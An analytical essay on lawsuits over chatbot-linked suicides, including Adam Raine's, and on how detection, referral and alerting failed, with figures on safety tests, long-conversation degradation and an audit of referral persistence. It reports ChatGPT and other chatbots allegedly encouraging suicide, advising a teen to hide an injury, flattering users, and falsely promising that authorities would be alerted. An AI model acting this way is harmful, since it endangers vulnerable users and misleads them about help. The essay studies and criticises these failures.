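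He might also not have turned to anyone. In December he was sharing a thought that many people would be ashamed to say aloud, and "I can't answer that" could have confirmed that it was unspeakable. The 2022 refusal wording didn't include a crisis line. By late March he had written that only ChatGPT knew about his attempts. If ChatGPT had ended the chat then, he would have lost the one place where he was disclosing them, with no person to take over. He could also have opened another chatbot with weaker safeguards.

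Edelson PC supports its position with an open letter from a group of clinicians, dated 17 September 2025. The clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any expression of suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and "cannot provide the support you need", and by directing the user to a trusted person or to 988. This referral is much better than the refusal of 2022, but OpenAI had marked a rather similar reply as a violation in its February 2025 Spec. In that reply, the assistant says it is not a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a crisis line number. OpenAI presumably considered it too cold, since the reply it approved begins with sympathy and offers much the same help.

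OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* argues for continuing the conversation. The company believes ChatGPT can offer "a supportive space for people to process what they're feeling" and guide them to friends, family or a professional. Gatekeeper training supports part of this, since a responder has to stay in the conversation to ask, listen and deal with the first "no". But gatekeepers keep talking in order to connect the person with help, rather than to provide that help themselves for nearly four hours a day.

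Neither side has strong evidence. The clinicians' letter is expert opinion, and OpenAI's statement is a company's belief about its own product. Randomly assigning suicidal people to a bare refusal would be hard to justify ethically. Researchers could more safely compare a short referral like the one in the letter with a referral followed by a question about what is keeping the person from contacting someone, and measure how many people in each group did so.

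Part of the disagreement disappears once whether to fulfill a request and whether to keep talking are treated as separate decisions. ChatGPT could have refused every request for help with dying and still talked with Adam about his anxiety, his mother and his brother. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec gives an example in which a user mentions money troubles and then asks what would otherwise be an ordinary shopping question. The assistant doesn't answer it, but says it is worried about the user's safety and urges them to contact a professional or a crisis line.

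It is harder to decide what a chatbot should do when the user keeps refusing help. It could ask what is stopping the user from getting help, suggest someone else to turn to, and become more insistent as the danger grows. That would have been a large improvement on the four replies, but the model that writes the replies can't contact anyone. In another of the Spec's examples, a user is frightened by a stranger outside the house, and OpenAI marks the assistant as overstepping when it says it is contacting the police. Without a separate way for the company to alert someone, even an excellent reply at that hour on 10 April would have depended on Adam deciding to wake his parents or call a crisis line.

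## When warning signs were detected and no person was alerted

Getting a suicidal user help from a person takes four steps. The software must detect the risk, the chatbot must change its reply, the user must see a referral, and the company must alert a person who can act. Any step can fail even if the earlier ones worked.

Either a moderation classifier or the language model itself can detect warning signs. A classifier scores each message, and the developer can easily write a rule that sends every chat scoring above 0.9, for example, to a reviewer. The language model can recognise the danger from the conversation and write that the user sounds suicidal, but this alerts no one unless the developer has given the model a way to send an alert.

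Mistakes do more harm at the later steps. A novelist who is shown a crisis line number by mistake loses a second or two. It is much worse for her if the company phones her mother at two in the morning or sends the police. A company should therefore be surer of the danger before it alerts someone than before it shows a crisis line number.

No public record shows that a company alerted anyone in the cases below, but the earlier steps differed from case to case. The last two rows are based mostly on allegations.

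| User and product | Sign of detection | Change in the reply | Referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pierre, Chai | Eliza asked about earlier suicidal thoughts | It asked if he still wanted to "join" it | None in the printed exchanges |
| Sewell Setzer, Character.AI | The persona asked whether he had a plan | It objected at times, always in character | None in the published exchanges |
| Juliana Peralta, Character.AI | Hero responded to her mention of a suicide letter | It told her to stop | It suggested telling people and going to therapy; no crisis pop-up |
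| Adam Raine, ChatGPT | ChatGPT named his suicidal ideation | Sometimes safer, sometimes much worse | More than 100, by OpenAI's count |
| Joshua Enneking, ChatGPT | ChatGPT discussed suicide with him at length | It allegedly agreed that suicide was the only way out | It allegedly said that the authorities would hear of an imminent plan |
| Zane Shamblin, ChatGPT | He described his plan as he carried it out | It allegedly encouraged him | A hotline number |

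Detection was rarely the main problem. These chatbots were already writing about suicide with the user, and nobody else was in the conversation.

### Four disclosed attempts

Adam told ChatGPT about the first of the four attempts before dawn on 22 March 2025, and said he felt like an idiot. In the reply that Edelson PC reprints, ChatGPT told him he was not one, went back over the attempt, said that he had "followed through", and called it the most vulnerable moment a person can live through. It was right to comfort him, but "followed through" made the attempt sound like an accomplishment. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT then discussed the method with him. When he added that nobody else knew, it thanked him for his trust.

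Earlier suicide attempts are among the most reliable signs of future risk, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that most AI systems have no access to that history. Adam, however, had told ChatGPT about his earlier attempts.

On 24 March he disclosed a second attempt, sent a photograph of an injury and asked whether anyone would notice it. ChatGPT said that people who knew him well might ask questions, then told him how to cover it up. The advice was worse than failing to alert someone, because it helped him hide the one sign that a person might have seen. He still tried to show the injury to his mother.

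ChatGPT responded better after Adam's third attempt, on 27 March. It warned him that he was still at serious risk even though he felt fine, and it suggested medical attention. The warning was accurate, but ChatGPT left it to a 16-year-old to get himself to a doctor. Within hours, he wrote that he wanted someone to find what he would leave in his room. He was, in effect, asking for a person to step in, and ChatGPT discouraged him.

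On 4 April he sent photographs of fresh injuries. ChatGPT gave him first-aid advice, but when he told it to shut up and said the injuries were minor, it moved on to his depression. When he then asked whether he should get them checked, ChatGPT suggested that he should and added, "I'm here with you." He later wrote that he would die by suicide that night, and a few hours after that, that he still wanted to. Both times, ChatGPT gave its usual gentle suggestions and continued the conversation.

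Early on 11 April, he sent his last photograph, which showed preparations for his death, and asked a practical question about them. ChatGPT answered the question and offered to talk about "whatever's behind the curiosity". After he explained, it wrote, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." It also recalled the date he had earlier chosen for his death. He died a few hours later.

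If OpenAI had told Adam's parents about the first disclosure, they would have had 20 days to act, though nobody can know whether that would have saved him.

### Where the scores came from

Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages in Adam's chats for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, but the system scored the final photograph at 0%.

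These percentages describe how confident the classifier was that a message belonged in the self-harm category, not the chance that Adam would die. More than half of the flagged messages (196 of 377) scored 50% or less, so the threshold for flagging must have been fairly low. The lawyers don't say whether the 377 include messages that ChatGPT wrote.

They write that OpenAI's systems recorded all this "in real-time", but cite no internal log in that passage. There are reasons to suspect that they calculated at least some of the figures afterwards. They credit the 0% to OpenAI's Moderation API, which outside developers can use to score text and images, and the family had found Adam's chats on his devices. They also report 213 mentions of "suicide" by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT, counts that anyone with the chats could have produced. They write only that conversation-level analysis "would have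 revealed" the warning signs if applied to his chats.

The public record doesn't show whether the 377 flags existed while Adam was alive. OpenAI may have been scoring messages as users sent them. It has said that it detects users who are planning to harm others, so it was running some kind of detection by August 2025.

If OpenAI's servers produced the scores at the time, the company held 23 high-confidence warnings about a boy whose age was in ChatGPT's memory, and there is no sign that it acted on them. If the lawyers produced the scores later, they show that OpenAI had a tool that could pick out the messages, but not that anyone at OpenAI had been warned. The tool may also have changed between Adam's death and the lawyers' test. OpenAI's moderation records, with their original timestamps, could settle when the scores were produced.

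The 0% is understandable if the classifier scored the image by itself, because an ordinary object can look harmless without the user's messages as context. The language model did have those messages, and its reply shows that it interpreted the photograph correctly. But it apparently had no way to raise an alarm.

Edelson PC also argues that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because ChatGPT refused on policy grounds when Adam asked for an image of a public figure. The refusal shows that OpenAI could block some requests automatically, but blocking the chat on 11 April would not have brought anyone to Adam.

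### The November suits

Four more families filed suits with similar allegations on 6 November 2025. Zane Shamblin, a Texas college student, started using ChatGPT for homework. His family told the court that the conversations became intensely emotional after OpenAI released GPT-4o, and PolitiFact reports that he and the chatbot began telling each other "I love you". He died by suicide in July 2025.

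Shamblin's parents' complaint includes a transcript of a final exchange that lasted for hours. They allege that ChatGPT failed to intervene even as he described his plan in real time, according to The Express Tribune's *Seven lawsuits accuse ChatGPT of triggering suicidal thoughts and delusions* (2025). According to Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by the family's lawyers, the chatbot repeatedly asked him whether it was time yet. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), from a separate suit against OpenAI, quotes the chatbot as writing "I'm not here to stop you" and "You're not rushing. You're just ready."

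ChatGPT also gave Zane a suicide hotline number, according to CNN's report on KTVZ. If the quotations are accurate, though, it contradicted that referral in the same conversation and clearly endorsed his plan when it wrote "You're just ready." A system that only records whether a referral appeared would still count this conversation as a success.

Amaurie Lacey's father and Joe Ceccanti's wife also sued, but much less is public about their cases. The lawyers' petition to combine the cases, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), describes both deaths in the same words as Zane's and Joshua's, alleging that each resulted from harms such as "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death". That wording blames ChatGPT but doesn't show what Amaurie or Joe disclosed or how the chatbot replied, so readers can't tell from it where the safeguards failed them.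 All four families allege that ChatGPT's conduct broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also allege manslaughter.

### What ChatGPT told Joshua about the authorities

Joshua Enneking, who lived in Florida, asked ChatGPT what kind of message would lead to "human review". ChatGPT replied that it would alert the authorities if a user described "imminent plans" with specifics, according to Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues OpenAI for Causing Consumers to Harm Themselves, Others*. On the day he died in August 2025, he gave it those specifics and updated it after each step. In Tech Justice Law's *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, his mother's lawyers write that he spent hours doing what the chatbot had indicated would get a person to save him, but that nobody came.

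The Florida Attorney General makes the same allegation but cites the Enneking complaint for it, and Daily Citizen was reporting on Florida's suit, so these accounts amount to one source. The full chat would show how ChatGPT worded the promise and whether it later retracted the promise.

Joshua's lawyers believe he asked what triggers a report because he was looking for a way to get help. What he did afterwards supports their reading. He had been told that detailed descriptions would attract attention, and he then described each step in detail, which someone trying to avoid a report would be unlikely to do.

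OpenAI's policy makes it very unlikely that the promise was true. In late August 2025, the company explained that a small team reviewed chats from users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and that it might refer imminent threats to the police. Techdirt quotes the company as adding that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases". Joshua had died earlier that month. The lawyers' claim that there was "no human review system" is too broad if the team already existed, but OpenAI would not have reported a case to the police if the user was a danger only to himself.

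ChatGPT could easily have written the promise without any such system behind it. Crisis lines and schools often explain when they have to tell someone, so a language model has been trained on many similar statements and can produce a plausible one. Developers can reduce the risk by giving the model an accurate description of what the service does and testing how it answers this question. A safe answer would have been: "I can't send anyone to you, and you shouldn't count on a person reading this. If you want someone to come, call or text 988 now, or call 911. Who is nearest to you tonight?"

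Falsely telling a user that help is coming may be more dangerous than promising nothing, because a user who believes it has a reason to wait instead of phoning someone.

### A million alerts a week

A company could alert a person whenever its software detects a suicidal user, but this is difficult because such users are a tiny share of a huge user base. PolitiFact reports that, in an October 2025 analysis, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users have chats that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT has 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The true number could be higher, since the estimate leaves out anyone the analysis missed.

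Suppose a detector finds 90% of these people and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It correctly flags 1.2 million × 0.9, or 1.08 million people. It also flags 798.8 million × 0.001, or about 0.8 million people who showed no such signs. In general, if p is the share of users at risk, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are correct is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

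Here that comes to 57%. The detection and false-alarm rates are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.08 million | 0.80 million | 57% | 120,000 |
| 90% | 1% | 1.08 million | 7.99 million | 12% | 120,000 |
| 60% | 0.01% | 0.72 million | 0.08 million | 90% | 480,000 |

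The third row shows what might happen if the company raised the threshold for an alert. Nearly all the alerts would then be correct, but the detector would miss four times as many people.

An accuracy figure is not very informative when so few users are at risk. According to OpenAI documentation cited by Edelson PC, the company's moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. With 0.15% of users at risk, a detector that never flagged anybody would be right about 99.85% of users. OpenAI's figure presumably comes from a test with a different mix of messages, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but a family would still need to know how many people the tool misses and how many it flags wrongly.

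Robert Litman's estimate of three or four in a hundred suggests that even a correct alert would usually concern someone who was not about to die. Sending police to 1.9 million homes a week would be absurd. Having trained staff read the chats would be expensive but possible. At five minutes each, the first row's alerts would take about 157,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for about 3,900 people.

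These numbers are a good reason not to call the police after a single flag, but a much weaker reason to do nothing about Adam. According to Edelson PC, he had disclosed four attempts, sent photographs and chosen a date, and his messages were producing more than 20 flags a week. A company could prioritize users like him for human review and leave most single flags to an automatic referral. OpenAI could count how many accounts would meet such a standard, and that count would be a much better guide to whether human review is practical than the 1.2 million figure.

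### Privacy and the police

OpenAI said privacy was its reason for not referring self-harm cases to the police. *Building the plane while flying it*, a newsletter from the privacy software company Osano, quotes the phrase "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Users who reacted to the August announcement were mostly angry about the loss of privacy. Al-Sibai, writing for Futurism, reported that people were incensed to learn OpenAI was scanning chats and might pass threats against others to the police. Techdirt argued that holding companies liable for these deaths reliably produces more surveillance and less privacy for everyone.

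The objection has some force. People tell a chatbot things because they expect nobody else to read them. If users expect to be reported, some will stop mentioning suicide, and the chatbot will be unable to refer them to anyone. Osano also asked what criteria OpenAI uses to judge that a user is a threat, how it trains its reviewers and what legal basis it has for passing on the data. Those questions also apply to self-harm. Clinicians work under enforceable rules about when they must act, and their patients can learn those rules in advance.

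A police visit can do harm. Some crisis lines call emergency services when they judge that a caller is in immediate danger, a practice called active rescue. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that active rescue is often fraught, especially for minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. A mistaken visit to one of the 0.8 million people in the example could frighten someone who was never in danger.

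But the privacy argument is much stronger against calling the police than against other kinds of human help. A chatbot could offer to connect the user to a crisis counsellor, or it could contact a friend the user had named beforehand. A trained reviewer could read the chat and write to the user directly, which is more intrusive but much less so than sending the police. By August 2025, OpenAI had accepted that staff would read some private chats to protect other people, so its objection can't have been to human review itself.

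In Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an expert at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health said that anyone with intent to die by suicide must "be connected to a human who's trained in suicide risk assessment". The woman in that story, Sophie Rottenberg, had a therapist, parents and a best friend, but confided in a ChatGPT therapist persona called Harry. Her mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot those people would have learned more about Sophie's distress and she might be alive today, though nobody can test that belief. The case shows that having people nearby isn't enough if none of them know about the risk. It is also a reason to alert someone the user already trusts rather than a stranger, because that person may be able to help for longer.

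### What exists now

OpenAI pledged new protections for teenagers on 16 September 2025, hours before Megan Garcia and other parents testified to the US Senate. Fortune (2025) reported that the pledge included efforts to detect users under 18. Parental controls followed that month and now include safety notifications for parents with linked accounts.

These notifications were the first of OpenAI's changes that could bring in a person automatically, but their reach is limited. The Florida Attorney General objects that OpenAI doesn't require teenagers to link their accounts, sends alerts only in "limited situations", and never lets a parent see what the child has written. The first objection is the most serious, because a teenager who is hiding something from his parents is unlikely to invite them to link accounts. The last is more doubtful, because a parent can act on a warning without reading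 the whole chat, and a child whose parents can read everything may stop writing. Some teenagers are in danger from a parent, which is a reason to let them name another adult to receive the alerts.

Parental alerts don't cover adults, and Zane, Joshua and Joe were all adults. The trusted-contact option that OpenAI announced in 2026 is meant for people like them. Because the user chooses the contact in advance, it avoids most of the privacy problem, and a false alarm leads to an awkward call from a friend instead of a visit from the police. But people have to set it up before they need it. OpenAI could offer it when users first mention feeling low, while they may still be willing to accept, and publish how many do.

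After the Shamblins sued, OpenAI told CNN, in a statement KTVZ carried, that it had updated ChatGPT's default model in early October to recognise and respond better to signs of distress. Better replies are useful, but they still leave the user to call for help.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include showing a crisis service referral to users who express suicidal thoughts. The law covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Character.AI and Chai easily fit that description. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT might too, when a user treats it as a friend, although its maker could dispute that.

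The law doesn't require an operator to alert anybody. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT's referrals to Adam might well have met the referral duty, though some of its other replies would have been hard to reconcile with a protocol for preventing suicidal content. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they have shown. Neither that figure nor OpenAI's count measures how many users reached a counsellor.

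## Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company wrote that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly directs someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that violates its safeguards.

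A long conversation is more likely than a short one to include an unsafe reply, even if the safeguards don't weaken. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, a chat with 100 replies has a 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, chance of containing at least one unsafe reply. OpenAI's statement implies that the chance of any given reply being unsafe also rises as the chat continues. Someone who sends 300 messages in a day, as Adam Raine did, faces both problems.

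### Possible causes

OpenAI didn't explain why its safety training might degrade. Several causes are plausible, and they could all affect the same chat.

One explanation is that developers mostly teach safety with short examples. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, point out that most safety training uses single harmful prompts and feedback on isolated replies. A model may therefore get thousands of corrections on how to answer a user's first mention of suicide, but very few on how to reply two hundred messages into a conversation with someone who has grown attached to it. Developers could train on longer conversations, but clinicians would need much more time to read and rate them.

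The chatbot's own earlier replies may also set a pattern, because they are part of the text that the model continues. If its last fifty replies were intimate and agreeable, another like them is a more likely continuation than a firm referral. Once the model has given way, that concession also stays in the text as an example. A similar process kept Sewell Setzer's "Dany" in role, except that ChatGPT and its user create the role together.

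Starting a new chat doesn't necessarily end the pattern, because ChatGPT can store details from one chat and use them in another. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI turned this memory feature on by default and Adam left it on. The lawyers allege that it stored his beliefs and influences, along with his statement that ChatGPT was his "primary lifeline", but that ChatGPT still assumed innocent intent in each new interaction. If so, the feature carried over details that made the chats feel personal without carrying over the risk they revealed. The "lifeline" remark, for example, encourages a warmer tone when used as a personal detail, but it also suggests that a boy has nobody else to turn to. OpenAI partly conceded this problem in August, when it said it was researching how to respond appropriately if someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another.

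Finally, software that judges each message alone can miss a danger that builds up over many messages. By Edelson PC's count, only 23 of the 377 flagged messages in Adam's chats scored above 90%, so a rule that required a score above 90% would have ignored the other 354. If twenty messages each scored 30% and the scores were independent, the chance that all twenty were false alarms would be 0.7^20, or less than 0.1%. Real scores aren't independent, since the same figure of speech could mislead the classifier every time, but together they are still much more informative than any single score. The language model can also fail to connect messages. Edelson PC alleges that ChatGPT accepted Adam's claim of a fictional purpose despite his earlier disclosures.

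### The 100% and 73.5% scores

The law firm Edelson PC argues that OpenAI overlooked this problem, and its main evidence is two test results. The firm says GPT-4o scored 100% when OpenAI tested it with single prompts about self-harm instructions, but 73.5% in multi-turn dialogues. It took the figures from the GPT-5 system card, a safety report that OpenAI published on 7 August 2025. The firm accuses OpenAI of manufacturing an "illusion of perfect safety scores".

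The scores are genuine, since OpenAI published the same ones that month in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a similar report on two open-weight models. Each score is the share of outputs that an AI grader did not find unsafe, so 73.5% means the grader found GPT-4o's output unsafe in slightly more than a quarter of the test cases.

But the second test was also harder. OpenAI's gpt-oss card describes it as "designed specifically to be more challenging", with longer and less straightforward conversations, and tells readers to expect lower scores. The 26.5-point drop therefore reflects both extra turns and harder material, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. GPT-4o's scores also fell on subjects unrelated to self-harm, such as non-violent crime, where its score went from 98.3% to 57.3%.

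It is fairer to compare different models on the same test, since they all faced the same difficulty.

| Model | Older test, self-harm | Newer test, self-harm instructions | Newer test, self-harm intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 99.5% | 91.0% | 95.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.4% | 89.9% | 89.3% |

GPT-4o and o4-mini looked equally safe on the older test, but on the newer one GPT-4o gave unsafe output about self-harm instructions 26.5% of the time, compared with 9.9% for o4-mini. These results support the criticism that GPT-4o's perfect score on the older test was a poor predictor of how it would handle difficult conversations, which is a narrower criticism than the one Edelson PC makes.

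These scores are weaker evidence for the lawyers' accusation that OpenAI "actively concealed" the danger. OpenAI described the harder test as new in August 2025, fifteen months after it launched GPT-4o, so it probably did not have the 73.5% figure at launch. But it could have built such a test sooner, since people were already having long conversations with ChatGPT.

### The same request, fifty replies later

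Salmani and Lewis provide cleaner evidence because they kept the harmful request the same and measured safety at different points in the conversation. They tested three open-weight models on two requests unrelated to suicide, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A simulated user pursued each request for up to 101 messages, including the model's replies.

| Point in the conversation | Share of safe replies, across models and requests |
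|---|---|
| First reply | 85% to 100% |
| Sixth reply | 38% to 61% |
| Fifty-first reply | 15% to 44% |

These figures show that a given reply became more likely to be unsafe, which is what OpenAI meant by degradation. Much of this increase happened within the first six replies, so a conversation doesn't have to last months before safeguards weaken.

As the longer conversations went on, the models' replies kept getting worse even though the simulated user's messages generally became safer, according to the AI classifier that graded both. Increasingly explicit requests therefore can't be the whole explanation. The result fits the idea that the models' earlier concessions set a pattern, but Salmani and Lewis caution that a user can still pursue the same goal through harmless-looking messages. They did not isolate a cause, and they relied on a single classifier. Their simulated user was also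 trying to get harmful information, whereas many people in distress want comfort. The study is good evidence that safeguards can weaken during a conversation, but it can't show how often this happens to suicidal users.

One of the three models was gpt-oss-20b, which had scored about 90% on OpenAI's newer self-harm tests. In the long conversations, its share of safe replies fell to 28% on one request and 38% on the other. The subjects and graders differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a good result on a multi-turn test may not hold for a conversation several times as long.

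### The objection that degradation is a distraction

Edelson PC calls degradation a real issue but also "a distraction meant to conceal the real problem", which it says was OpenAI's decision to remove the rule against discussing self-harm. The firm adds that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning, even in a first exchange. If that is correct, the length of the chat can't explain why warnings were missing from first exchanges.

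The Model Spec revisions loosened the rules less than the lawyers claim, but looser rules and the weakening of safeguards in long conversations could both have contributed. The lawyers make both arguments, since elsewhere they treat OpenAI's August statement as an admission that the company knew of a flaw and kept the product on the market.

The full Raine logs could help show which of the two explanations mattered more. If the looser rules mattered most, unsafe replies should have been common even at the beginning of chats. If degradation mattered most, unsafe replies should have been concentrated late in long chats and become rarer after Adam opened a new one, unless stored memory caused them to return. The printed excerpts can't settle this because the lawyers give dates for most of them but not their positions in a chat.

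Restoring the old refusal rule might not solve the problem either. A model learns to refuse through the same kind of safety training that OpenAI says may degrade. The models that Salmani and Lewis tested also became much more likely to comply after initially refusing. OpenAI could probably enforce a refusal more reliably with software outside the model.

### Austin Gordon's warning to ChatGPT

Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old in Colorado, raised the danger with ChatGPT himself. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued OpenAI in January 2026 after he died by suicide. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* dates his death to November 2025, while *Tell Everyone* (Cole, 2026) dates it to October.

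Gordon began using ChatGPT in early 2023, mostly for silly stories and inside jokes with his partner. On Valentine's Day 2024, according to Cole, he told it he loved it to see what it would reply. It wrote, "I appreciate you too." By 2025, when he called it Juniper and it called him Seeker, its answer was "I love you too." The long relationship may have caused the change, but OpenAI had also replaced the underlying model with GPT-4o between the two replies, and nobody has published a test that separates the two effects.

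OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back within days after users protested. Harrison Dupré reports in *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back "Inherently Dangerous" GPT-4o* that Gordon greeted the old model with relief and that it told him it had "felt the break" too. On 28 August, two days after the Raines sued, he asked it about Adam's death. ChatGPT first dismissed the story as rumours, then called the case a "collapse of every safeguard" when he showed it evidence.

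Gordon then told ChatGPT that Adam's chats echoed the way it talked to him. The chatbot replied that intimacy like theirs was "exactly what can go wrong", but insisted that their relationship was different and added, "I'm aware of the danger." Spider's Web's *ChatGPT miał zabić człowieka. Zarzuty są naprawdę ciężkie* (2026) reports that it assured him the same thing would not happen to him. The quotations that Harrison Dupré published are more cautious, although telling a worried man that his case is different is similarly reassuring.

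ChatGPT described the problem well, but its description couldn't control what it wrote later. The statement "I'm aware of the danger" was predicted text, like the rest of its output. It didn't change the model or its safeguards, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it led to an alert.

On 8 October, Gordon opened a new chat that grew to 289 pages. His mother alleges that ChatGPT described death in soothing, poetic language in that chat and, the next day, helped him turn a favourite childhood book into what she calls a "suicide lullaby". He was seeing a therapist and a psychiatrist at the time. If ChatGPT had drawn on the August conversation in October, it could have written: "In August you were worried that I talk to you the way I talked to Adam. I'm worried about that now. Are you thinking about suicide? Could you show this chat to your therapist today, or call or text 988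 with me here?"

The alleged lullaby came on the second day of a chat that lasted for weeks, so the chat's length alone does not explain it well. The familiarity built up over the previous year and GPT-4o's tendency to flatter may each have mattered more. OpenAI told CBS News that Gordon's death was a "very tragic situation" and that it was reviewing the filings.

### OpenAI's repairs

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had moved sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. The published accounts of Gordon's case don't show whether any of his October chat went to a safer model. Switching models would help with a flaw in GPT-4o, but the pattern in the existing text would carry over if the new model continued from it.

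OpenAI reported that GPT-5's score on its harder multi-turn test rose from 80.5% in August to 89.0% in October for self-harm instructions, and from 87.4% to 93.3% for self-harm intent. It cautioned that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that the updated model was more than 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. In results OpenAI published in March 2026, three later models scored 84.5%, 92.0% and 91.1% on self-harm in newer tests that simulate extended conversations. Because the tests were different, the lower scores don't prove that ChatGPT got worse, but the 95% figure is hard to rely on without knowing which conversations OpenAI used.

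OpenAI addressed the memory problem more directly in May 2026, when *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk. A separately trained model writes the notes. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They could carry a suicidal disclosure from one chat into the next, which ordinary memory allegedly failed to do for Adam. It is less clear that they would have helped Gordon, because in the published part of the August exchange he expressed worry about the chatbot but no intention to die.

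OpenAI says that, in its own tests, these updates improved safe responses by 50% in long self-harm conversations and by 39% for suicide and self-harm across separate conversations. It gave no starting rates, so the final rates are unknown. A 50% improvement could take a model from 60% safe to 90% safe, or from 40% to 60%, which would leave four in ten replies unsafe in difficult cases.

The summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score deserves more attention than OpenAI gives it, because an inaccurate summary could make ChatGPT treat someone as suicidal when they aren't, or could leave out an important disclosure.

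### What happens when the user says no

Chatbots can stop referring users to outside help early in a conversation. In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies, 150 with each. Every conversation began with one of 15 messages disclosing suicidal thoughts. If the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user kept declining, up to ten times, until a reply contained no referral. The user then switched to medieval history for ten more messages, to test whether the chatbot would raise the matter again.

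Every chatbot would have passed a test of first replies alone. All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and in 99.7% of them it came in the first reply. Nearly all the referrals named a specific resource, and 72.6% of first replies also asked about the user's safety.

The researchers measured persistence as the number of user refusals after which a chatbot still recommended outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest average, at 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had the highest, at 9.94. In at least half of their conversations, eight chatbots stopped recommending outside help as soon as the user first declined it. In one such conversation, Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It asked about the user's safety but no longer mentioned anyone else who could help.

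Persistence alone is a poor measure of a good response, as a few of the chatbots show.

| Chatbot | Conversations with a referral after all ten refusals | Conversations with a new referral after the change of subject | Replies to refusals that asked about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 54.7% | 99.2% |
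| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 34.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 76.0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 1.3% | 83.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but hardly ever asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the referral almost every time, but it always asked about safety and usually suggested outside help again later. Neither behaved much like a trained gatekeeper. Across all the chatbots, only 173 of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user from getting it. GLM 5.3 asked this most often, in 12.2% of its replies to refusals.

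Chatbots that stopped making referrals sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. The inverse correlation was strong (−0.80, where −1 is perfect). ChatGPT had presented itself this way when it offered to keep Adam's pain to "just us".

Chatbots were somewhat more persistent when the disclosure was more severe. They persisted for an average of 4.27 refusals when the user expressed intent, compared with 3.01 when the user expressed a passive wish to be dead. They returned to the referral after the change of subject in 68.4% of the conversations about intent and 40.0% of those about passive thoughts. But persistence depended much more on which chatbot the person was using than on how much danger they seemed to be in.

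Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version was less persistent in every pair. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI pairs. It fell very little in the two Claude pairs because the older versions were already close to zero. The audit can't show whether training rewards or something else caused the declines. Whatever the cause, a company can't assume that an upgrade will preserve a chatbot's persistence.

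These results reflect users' refusal of help more than the length of the conversation. Every conversation was a new session with no stored memory, and the user sent at most about two dozen messages. When a chatbot drops the referral in its second reply, the conversation is too short for its safety training to have degraded in the way OpenAI described. The chatbot may be treating "no thanks" as a preference to respect, as it would in a conversation about restaurants. If so, training on longer dialogues would help only if they included users refusing help and showed the chatbot continuing to encourage them to seek it.

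The audit has other limits. The simulated user had no age or history and always refused in the same words, whereas real people explain themselves, hesitate and change their minds. The researchers tested the models through an API without any system prompt, so the results don't reflect protections companies add to their consumer apps, such as OpenAI's safety summaries. All the conversations were in English.

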